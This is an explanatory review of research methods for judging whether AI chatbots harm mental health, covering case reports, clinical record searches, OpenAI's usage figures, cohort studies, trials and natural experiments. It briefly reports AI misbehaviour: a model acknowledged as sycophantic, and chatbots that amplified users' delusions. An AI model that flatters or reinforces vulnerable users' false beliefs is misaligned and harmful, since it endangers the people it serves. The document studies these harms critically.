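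Publicity is a particular problem for chatbots because so many of the known cases come from the press. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles about 36 cases from a four-month period. Of the 61 articles with complete data, 35 reported a death by suicide, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and one drew on police or medical documents. Editors choose the most shocking cases, so these proportions are a poor guide to what usually happens to users.

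The PRR works best for rare events that doctors readily blame on drugs, such as certain severe skin reactions, and poorly for common conditions. If delusions made up 1 percent of the 2,000 reports about other chatbots, six reports of delusions among the 200 about one chatbot would pass all three thresholds. If depression made up 30 percent, 120 reports of depression would be required. Most cases of depression would never reach the database, because a doctor who sees a depressed patient has no particular reason to ask about chatbots. Long latency makes a report even less likely, since few people connect a problem with something they started doing years before. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend healthcare databases for events with a high background rate, because these record illnesses whether or not anyone suspects a cause.

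### Searching hospital records

Two research groups have searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots. One study, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, came out in February 2026 and covered 53,974 patients of the psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. Researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers independently judged whether each note was compatible with harm. They agreed that it was for 38 patients, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five with eating disorders.

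The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of the total, but the researchers warn against treating this as a rate. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the group, believes that the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". Mentions of harm rose over time, though Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. The definition of harm was also broad enough to include delusions about chatbots, even though people with psychosis have long had delusions about new technology. The notes of another 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as learning about symptoms or relieving loneliness.

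*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched for AI-related terms and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, which left 73. They classed 28 as cases of AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

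The 28 cases are 0.013 percent of the patients. The Danish figure for delusions alone, 11 out of 53,974, is similar at 0.02 percent. Both figures measure how often clinicians wrote about the problem, and both would be higher if the researchers had divided by patients with psychosis instead of everyone in care.

Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 cases by the role the chatbot seemed to play. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, was the object of the delusion in six, and had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in three. One case fitted none of these categories. These are judgments based on clinical notes and an unvalidated rating system, and the notes may omit early symptoms that patients hid. Still, they suggest that worsening of existing symptoms is more common than new psychosis in previously healthy people.

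Seventeen of the 28 patients (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users and eight of the 28 with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that clinicians ask more about recent events when they meet a patient with psychosis for the first time.

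In 24 of the 28 cases, the chatbot use appeared in the notes after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. OpenAI has acknowledged that this model could be sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. But about 57 percent of the study period came after the release, so a steady rate would have put about 16 of the 28 cases there. Growing use of chatbots and growing awareness among clinicians could explain some or all of the eight cases above that number.

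Neither study compared users with similar patients who did not use chatbots, so neither can show what would have happened without chatbot use. Showing that would require following both groups over time. In January 2026, the UCSF team and researchers at Stanford University announced a study that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. This could at least establish whether symptoms tended to appear before or after the heavy use.

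### OpenAI's weekly figures

Unlike drug regulators, chatbot companies know how many people use the product and can search what those people write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, in a given week, 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group, so the percentages can't be added together.

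Shah and Morrin convert the 0.07 percent into 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. With that many users, 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

It is unclear how many of these people were really ill. OpenAI compares its method to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 200 in every million users have psychosis or mania in a given week. Software that recognises 80 percent of them finds 160. If it also wrongly flags 540 of the other 999,800 users, an error rate of about 0.05 percent, it flags 700 people in total. That is exactly 0.07 percent of users, but fewer than one in four of those flagged would be ill. The software would also miss 40 people who were ill, along with anyone whose messages gave no hint of illness.

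A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could range from 0.07 percent, if the same users showed signs every week, to about 3.6 percent, if different users did each week. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 percent "converges with" OpenAI's estimates, but this agreement means little. Their figure counts patients over more than three years whose clinicians noted a harmful effect of chatbot use, while OpenAI's counts users whose messages matched certain patterns in a single week, whatever the reason. The match between the Danish 0.07 percent and OpenAI's figure is a coincidence for the same reason.

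OpenAI published no comparison with non-users, or with the same users before they started using ChatGPT, so we can't tell from these figures whether ChatGPT caused any of these problems. But the figures show that very many people talk to ChatGPT during what may be a crisis, so how it responds matters even if it caused none of the crises.

Repeated measurements could be more informative, for example if the weekly share rose sharply after a new model came out. But OpenAI warns that its methods will change and that future figures may not be comparable with these. To compare figures over time, outsiders would need the company to apply the same method to old and new conversations.

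### Who has to report harm from chatbots

An October 2025 article in Psychiatric Times said its authors knew of no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. Several reporting schemes now exist, but none works like the ones for drugs.

Volunteers and research organisations run public databases of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. These are useful for finding cases, but much of their content comes from the news, and their entries vary widely in scope. For example, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is a single entry for the whole Aarhus study. According to the entry, chatbot use "directly led to" worsening mental health, but the researchers stressed that they had not demonstrated a causal link. Counting such entries as confirmed cases would therefore overstate the evidence that AI caused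 the harm.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, or certain other outcomes. This rule works when a system gives a patient the wrong dose, but when a user gradually becomes depressed, the provider can reasonably say it doesn't know whether its chatbot led to the illness. Drug reporting avoids this problem because the person reporting only has to suspect that the drug caused the harm.

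California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, instead requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The numbers will be hard to interpret, because a company whose referrals double may have twice as many suicidal users or may have become better at recognising them. The reports will also not contain individual cases that a reviewer could assess.

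In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products *may* have caused or contributed to, which is closer to the practice with drugs. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. However, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what the company sells it for, so a general chatbot usually falls outside the rules even if many people use it as a therapist.

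Some researchers want a system designed for AI. In 2021, the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the name "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring harm from algorithms in healthcare. Balendran and colleagues have since described how it might work. Patients, clinicians, developers and anyone else in contact with a system could report a suspected harm. Each report would include the exact version of the system, the events leading up to the problem, and other software that might have contributed. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, also call for adverse event reporting and post-release monitoring for consumer chatbots.

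Balendran and colleagues also suggest equivalents of stopping and restarting a drug. Engineers could try to reproduce an error under the same conditions, then remove or change one component at a time to find which one was responsible. With chatbots, this would mean replaying a conversation to the original model and to others. Shah and Morrin's patient did this informally after recovering. He gave a different model the same prompt, and it advised him to see a doctor. A company that keeps its old models could run thousands of such tests without putting anyone at risk. These tests would show whether a safer reply was possible, but not whether that reply would have kept the user well.

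## Following users over time: mental health

A cohort study follows people with different exposure to chatbots over time and compares their outcomes. The researchers recruit people who are still well and count everyone, including those who don't fall ill, so they can calculate the risk in each group. This shows how often people who never use a chatbot fall ill, which case reports and replayed conversations don't show.

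### Imitating a trial

A careful way to design a cohort study is to write down the randomised trial one would run if ethics and money allowed, then imitate each part of it with observed data. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation. Parikh and colleagues list it among the methods suited to AI. Their proposed study of chatbot use and new depression among 13- to 17-year-olds can be set out this way:

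| | Ideal trial | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13- to 17-year-olds never diagnosed with depression | The same |
| Exposure | Researchers assign daily chatbot use or none for 12 months | Teenagers choose, and researchers record their use through surveys and app logs |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | Day a teenager qualifies and either starts daily use or doesn't |
| Outcome | A diagnosis of depression, or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire | The same |
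| What makes the groups alike | Chance | Adjustment for earlier mental health, family income and status, social media use and friendships |

Parikh and colleagues don't specify when follow-up starts, but a poor choice can reverse the result. In a hypothetical study, 1,000 teenagers start using a chatbot daily and 1,000 don't. The chatbot has no effect on depression, and 50 in each group become depressed during the year. Half of the depressed users lose interest and stop using it. If the researchers count only those who kept going for 12 months as exposed, they will find 25 cases among 975 users (2.6 percent) and 75 among the other 1,025 teenagers (7.3 percent). The relative risk would be 0.35, and a chatbot with no effect would appear to prevent most depression. Grouping teenagers by what they did at the start avoids this error, although it makes a real effect look smaller if many of them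 later switch groups.

If a study recruited people who had already used chatbots for years, excluding those with earlier depression would also exclude anyone who had become depressed because of their first months of use, leaving only users who had not been harmed in this way.

Parikh and colleagues also warn that the effect of a chatbot will be hard to separate from the effect of giving up other activities. If a girl chats until two in the morning and becomes depressed from lack of sleep, the lost sleep is a mediator, and researchers should not adjust for it.

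### Which came first

Excluding teenagers with a diagnosis doesn't exclude those whose mood is already getting worse. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring symptoms at the start and at short intervals afterwards. They can also leave out cases that appear in the first few months, since many of these probably began before the chatbot use.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier afterwards. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

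In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the possibility that chatbots worsen loneliness the "more surprising and important" result. It is also the less certain one, because it depends on which measure the researchers use, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

There is even less evidence on adolescents. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the research and calls studies that follow adolescents over time "especially limited". It describes one from China in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This fits reverse causation, but dependence is not the same as amount of use, so the study doesn't show that heavy use is harmless.

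### Confounders that change along the way

A teenager's loneliness in March may affect both how much they use a chatbot in April and whether they are depressed by December. Adjusting only for loneliness at the start of the study would not account for loneliness that developed later. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that Folk and Dunn tracked breakups, house moves and other major events for this reason.

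Adjusting for loneliness as it changes causes a different problem. If chatbot use in February made the teenager lonely in March, loneliness is a mediator as well as a confounder.

Weighting offers a way out. Take 2,000 teenagers halfway through a study, half of them lonely. Three-quarters of the lonely ones use chatbots heavily, compared with one-quarter of the others. Over the next six months, 12 percent of the lonely and 4 percent of the others become depressed, however much they use chatbots:

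- The heavy users are 750 lonely teenagers, with 90 cases, and 250 others, with 10. Their risk is 10 percent.
- The light users are 250 lonely teenagers, with 30 cases, and 750 others, with 30. Their risk is 6 percent.

The relative risk is about 1.7, and loneliness accounts for all of the increase. The researchers then weight each person by one divided by the share of similar people who had the same level of use. A lonely heavy user counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33 people, and a lonely light user counts as 1/0.25, or four. After weighting, the heavy-use and light-use groups each represent 1,000 lonely teenagers and 1,000 others, with 160 cases among those 2,000. The risk is 8 percent in both groups, so the relative risk is 1.

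Researchers repeat this weighting at every survey and multiply each person's weights together. This method is called a marginal structural model. It removes the influence of loneliness on who uses chatbots without holding loneliness constant, so the estimate still includes any harm that chatbots do by making people lonelier. But it can correct only for factors the researchers measured, at the times they measured them.

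### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Some confounders will always go unrecorded. The E-value is a way to judge how much they could matter. It is the smallest relative risk that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away a result completely. For a relative risk (RR) above 1, the formula is

$$\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

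For a relative risk of 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or 2.37. A hidden trait could explain the whole result if it was 2.37 times as common among users as among non-users and also multiplied the risk of depression by 2.37. If either link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The E-value is 19.5 for a relative risk of 10, as with smoking and lung cancer, but only 1.28 for a relative risk of 1.05.

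In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, daily AI users had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. Treating this as a relative risk of 1.3, which is generous because odds ratios exaggerate the relative risk of common conditions, gives an E-value of 1.92. A confounder such as a recent divorce or job loss might be strong enough to explain the association.

The E-value formula deals only with confounding, so even a high E-value doesn't rule out explanations such as reverse causation, errors in recording exposure, or people leaving the study.

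### Enough people, for long enough

New depression is uncommon enough that a cohort has to be large. If 5 percent of users and 4 percent of non-users become depressed in a year, the number needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{(0.05 - 0.04)^2} \approx 6{,}700$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The 6,700 people in each group must still be in the study at the end. If only 37 percent stayed, as in a recent year-long study of chatbot users, researchers would have to recruit about 18,000 per group.

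Recruiting more people makes up for the lost numbers but not for any bias in who leaves. Suppose 10 percent of users and 10 percent of non-users become depressed. Half of the non-users drop out, whether depressed or not, so their measured risk is still 10 percent. Among 1,000 users, 450 of the 900 who are not depressed drop out, but only 20 of the 100 who are depressed do. That leaves 80 cases among 530 people, or 15 percent, so the relative risk appears to be 1.5 instead of 1. If depressed users were more likely to leave, the same bias could hide a real harm.

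### A year with Character.AI

The study with 37 percent retention is one of the longest so far. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys asked about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging, which the researchers combined into a well-being score. They also measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

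People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start generally still did a year later, when the more intensive users had lower well-being. According to the paper's subtitle, companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction". That may be true, but the data fit other explanations about as well.

Timing is a problem for the researchers' argument because baseline use had no significant direct link with later well-being (a standardised coefficient of −0.03, where −1 would mean a fall of one standard deviation in well-being for each standard deviation of extra use). This figure leaves out any harm that came about through continued use. The researchers estimate that indirect part by multiplying the link from use at the start to use a year later (0.42) by the link from use a year later to well-being at that time (−0.08). The product is about −0.03, which brings the total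 to roughly −0.06.

The second link connects two answers from the same survey. If feeling low leads people to use chatbots, this link would be negative even if chatbots did no harm, and so would the product of the two links. Zhang and colleagues replaced use at follow-up with simulated values for earlier in the year. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the simulated use got closer to the starting value. Reverse causation would produce this pattern, but so would a harm that depends mostly on recent use.

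The claim about human interaction has the same weakness, because the researchers measured time spent with other people only in the second survey. Someone whose friends moved away might become unhappy and also turn to a chatbot. The lack of company would then be a confounder rather than a step between chatbot use and unhappiness.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people at the start and 4.41 among the 439 who returned. People with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return, so the two averages describe different sets of people and their difference doesn't by itself show a decline. Intensive users were also less likely to return. Most of the dropout occurred because about 60 percent of the original participants were no longer active on the website that had recruited them. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction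 for dropout but acknowledge that it can't remove bias from traits they didn't measure.

Everyone in the study had already used Character.AI for more than a month, and half had used it for over a year, so the study had no group of non-users and no record of how people felt before they started. It is good evidence that intensive use persists and that intensive users are less happy, but weak evidence that the chatbots made them less happy.

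### Trials that compare one chatbot with another

Random assignment rules out reverse causation and confounding, but only for what researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

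Fang and colleagues found no overall effect of the type of chatbot or conversation on these outcomes. Other writers often repeat a different result from the trial. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), for example, cites it as finding that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But the participants chose to spend that extra time, so this result is a correlation even though it comes from a trial. Loneliness could have led some participants to use the chatbot more. To learn what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign the amount of time at random.

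Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, went further by assigning participants to chatbots that encouraged a relationship to different degrees. They adjusted the internal workings of one model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and full of talk about its supposed feelings. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones, with an estimated difference of zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). This makes a large average effect over four weeks very unlikely.

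The study did find effects on attachment. People assigned to the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues also looked for participants who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of developing dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. Nobody knows whether people with this pattern become ill later.

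Participants assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics. That comparison is randomised too, but it doesn't show that emotional conversations did harm, because the political ones may have helped. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Emotional health was better in the politics group than in this third group, and about the same in the emotional group. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison could reflect other differences between the groups.

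### Trials that take the chatbot away

The trials by Fang and Kirk can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one. De Freitas (2026) makes this criticism of Fang's trial and of Folk and Dunn's survey in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include a group without AI. They assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

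Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships. This is again a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Their main measure of impact counted both help and harm, so a high score didn't mean that relationships had suffered.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Half had to stop for 14 days and the other half for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and that group also reported more in-person contact with other people. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would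 normally have sought from AI. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

This is the best evidence so far that everyday chatbot use may make people slightly lonelier, but the result is uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to do them good. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others. That group was also more likely to complete the final survey (86 percent against 74 percent), although Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after correcting for this. The trial excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have missed the most dependent users.

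The loneliness effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while hours of daily use made no difference. One might expect this if the effect built up over years. But the trial didn't assign account age, and early adopters may differ from other users in many ways.

### Products built to help

Some trials have found benefits, mostly from software designed for mental health. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* cites a 2023 meta-analysis in which conversational agents reduced depression and distress, although the trials were short and their results varied widely.

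Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave about half of 486 US students access to Flourish, an app with an AI coach that encourages actions such as thanking a friend, and put the rest on a waiting list. Over six weeks, the app users gained slightly in positive mood, belonging and resilience, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. None of the 11 trends in the main results table would be statistically significant after a strict correction for running 11 tests, and the students on the waiting list knew they weren't getting the app. Two authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. Another author, De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it.

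The improvements were much larger in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot called Ash. Depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks and were still that much lower after a year. But there was no comparison group, and people tend to sign up for help when they feel particularly bad, so many would have improved anyway. The sample also included only people who completed at least one follow-up, and just 35 percent used Ash in the second half of the year. Hull and colleagues argue that the improvement was greater than other studies report for placebos or natural recovery. That makes a benefit plausible, but a randomised trial would be a much better test. Some of the authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

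Companion chatbots can also offer brief comfort. De Freitas reviews experiments, including some of his own, in which talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger. The relief continued over a week of daily use but didn't build up. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met beforehand.

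### Weeks and years

A four-week trial is too short to measure most new illness. If 5 percent of users and 4 percent of non-users become depressed over a year, at a steady rate, only about 0.38 and 0.31 percent do so in four weeks. Detecting that difference would take roughly 92,000 people per group, compared with 6,700 over a full year. Short trials therefore measure loneliness or mood scores, which can change in everybody.

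Even a change in scores may be too slow for a short trial to detect. Detecting a decline of 0.02 standard deviations a month in a four-week trial would require about 39,000 people per group. If the decline continued at the same rate for three years, it would reach 0.72 standard deviations, a serious loss. It might equally level off after two months and never matter. A four-week trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, however well researchers run it.

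Extending a short-term trend is risky because people adapt. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. The improvement in mood after each conversation with a warm version also shrank over the month. A one-week trial would have given too favourable a picture of how people felt about these chatbots. For other outcomes, a short trial could just as easily overstate the harm.

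A trial that takes AI away for two weeks doesn't solve the problem either. If someone has lost friends through years of use, two weeks without ChatGPT won't bring them back, so the trial would underestimate the harm. It could also overestimate the harm if people enjoy the novelty of a break and then return to their old habits.

Long cohort studies therefore remain necessary, particularly for adolescents. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for studies that measure young people's chatbot use and suicidal thoughts often enough to see which changes first. These studies would also record whether participants get treatment, because using a chatbot might lead them to put off seeking it. One suggestion is to recruit adolescents already at high risk, such as patients on psychiatric wards. Such a study could be much smaller. Detecting a difference between risks of 30 and 24 percent takes only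 about 860 people per group, far fewer than for 5 and 4 percent, although the relative risk is the same. But the results might not apply to the far larger number of adolescents who have never been seriously ill.

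## Natural experiments: bans, launches, outages and withdrawn models

In a cohort study, people choose how much to use a chatbot, and whatever drives that choice can distort the result. A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that changes exposure for some people and not others. If a government blocks a chatbot, for example, lonely and sociable users lose it on the same day. Parikh and colleagues expect new regulations and changes to safety filters to provide such events.

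### Subtracting one change from another

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that country A blocks chatbots, its neighbour B doesn't, and researchers measure depression in both, with higher scores being worse:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (blocked) | 8.0 | 8.3 | +0.3 |
| Country B (not blocked) | 6.0 | 6.8 | +0.8 |

Looking only at A, the block seems to have made people slightly more depressed. But scores rose in B as well, and by more. The method subtracts B's change from A's:

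$$(\bar{Y}_{A,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{A,\text{before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{B,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{B,\text{before}}) = 0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average score. The block appears to have lowered depression by half a point.

This is correct only if A's score would also have risen by 0.8 without the block, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the two countries' scores moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven. Because A and B started at different levels, the estimate also depends on whether researchers assume equal changes in points or in percentages. B's score rose by 13 percent, and if A's would have risen by the same percentage, it would have reached about 9.1. The effect of the block would then be −0.8.

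Comparisons sometimes fail the check for similar trends before a launch. ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, so *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared different kinds of online community rather than different countries. Some handled factual questions that a chatbot could answer, while others offered support based on personal experience. But the gap between the two kinds was already changing before the launch, at a rate nearly as large as any effect the researchers hoped to detect. A wider gap afterward would therefore be weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

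A launch that reaches some places first gives a better comparison. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a petition website that introduced an AI writing tool in some countries but not others. It found that the tool changed how people wrote their petitions but not what the petitions achieved.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook also arrived in stages, which allowed researchers to study its effect on mental health. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at one college after another, and students needed a college email address to join. It opened to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, collected the opening dates for 775 colleges, many of them from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They combined these with more than 430,000 responses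 to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

With many colleges and dates, the subtraction becomes a regression:

$$Y = \alpha_g + \delta_t + \beta \times \text{Facebook}_{gt} + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

$Y$ is a student's score on an index of poor mental health. The term $\alpha_g$ accounts for lasting differences between groups of colleges, and $\delta_t$ for changes that affect all students at the same time, such as a recession. $\text{Facebook}_{gt}$ is 1 if group $g$ had Facebook at the time of survey $t$, and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the effect of its arrival.

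In the researchers' preferred version, which uses a separate $\alpha$ for each college, poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. They estimate that this means two more students in every 100 with depression, above a baseline of 25. Because Facebook reached whole campuses, the figure includes any effect on students who didn't join but whose friends did. A trial that pays isolated individuals to quit would miss most of any such effect.

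The standard regression can underestimate slow harms because it sometimes compares colleges that are just getting Facebook with colleges that already have it. If harm builds up over time, students at the earlier colleges are still getting worse, so the effect on the new ones looks too small. Braghieri and colleagues also used newer methods that leave out these comparisons. With those methods, the estimated effect grew with time since Facebook's arrival, while the standard regression's estimates stayed fairly flat.

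The main objection is that the colleges that got Facebook first differed from those that got it last. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that the first group consisted of elite universities, while the last included community colleges. Students in the first group had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the estimated effect. Groups that differ this much at the start may not follow parallel trends. Leaving out either the first or the last group makes the result statistically insignificant. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040.

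Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had Facebook the longest, so leaving it out could make the average effect look too small. They also found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived. Eckles, who used to work for Facebook, answered that the estimates for those earlier years are too imprecise to rule out substantial divergence. Both points are fair. An estimate of 0.059 is statistically compatible with 0.085, so leaving out the first group doesn't refute the finding, but it does show how much the result depends on comparing places like Harvard with community colleges.

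Another analysis in the study avoids this comparison by looking at students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years. The study is much better evidence than a survey of users at one point in time, but it applies to the Facebook of 2004 to 2006, which had no feed of posts.

### From an average effect to an effect on users

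A natural experiment usually changes the behaviour of only some of the people it reaches, which dilutes the average effect. If an event changes use by 10 percentage points and the average outcome by 0.02 standard deviations, the implied effect on those whose use changed is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.10} = 0.2 \text{ standard deviations}$$

About 85 percent of students joined Facebook where it was available. If Facebook affected only those who joined, the effect on them would be 0.085 divided by 0.85, or 0.10. If it affected only the other 15 percent, the effect on them would have to be 0.57, which Braghieri and colleagues consider implausibly large.

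The division is valid only if the event affects the outcome solely by changing use. Suppose news coverage of a ban makes people anxious and adds another 0.01 to the average. The calculation then gives 0.3 instead of 0.2, because dividing by 0.10 multiplies any error by ten. The result also describes only people whose use the event changed, which excludes anyone so attached to a chatbot that they get around a ban.

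Dilution also makes effects hard to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of 0.02, researchers would need about 78,000 survey responses from each group both before and after the event. They would need only about 780 each time if they knew in advance whose use would change and surveyed only those people and a similar comparison group.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April. People in Italy lost the service while those in neighbouring countries kept it. Three analyses looked at software developers on GitHub, a site that records the code people publish. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported a sharp drop in output. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity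 Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more data and reached a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (2025) followed developers for longer.

| | Comparison countries | Period after the ban | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | 2 working days | Software releases | Down about 50% among users who listed an employer or other organisation |
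| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | Whether a user produced anything that day | No clear overall change; up about 8% among less experienced users |
| *Beyond Code* | France, Portugal | 4 weeks | Number of contributions | Down 6.4% |

The 50 percent drop is from a low base, since developers made a release on only 2.4 percent of days, and broader measures of output in the same paper didn't change significantly. The increase among less experienced developers in the second version would fit with ChatGPT's errors having slowed them down. *Beyond Code* has the advantage of covering a longer period, and its Italian developers followed a similar trend to the others in the weeks before the ban.

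The ban also left people in Italy with ways to use AI. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped within days, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, remained available. These studies therefore measure the effect of losing official access to one product, and the effect of having no AI at all could be larger. Italian developers were also still exposed to ChatGPT indirectly, for example when they worked with code that colleagues abroad had written with it.

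Good Friday fell a week after Italy's ban, so a drop in work might have reflected the holiday. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested this by pretending the ban had happened a week earlier, and by looking at the week before Easter 2022. Neither test produced the same pattern. But only Italy had a ban, and no statistical test can fully separate its effects from those of other events there that month.

In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues made a closer comparison, between financial analysts in Italy and foreign analysts who covered the same companies. News about a company would have reached both groups, but the analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts. The researchers also ran software that detects AI-written text and found that the Italian analysts were using AI less. Without such a check, a finding of no effect is hard to interpret, because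 the ban may not have changed how much people used AI.

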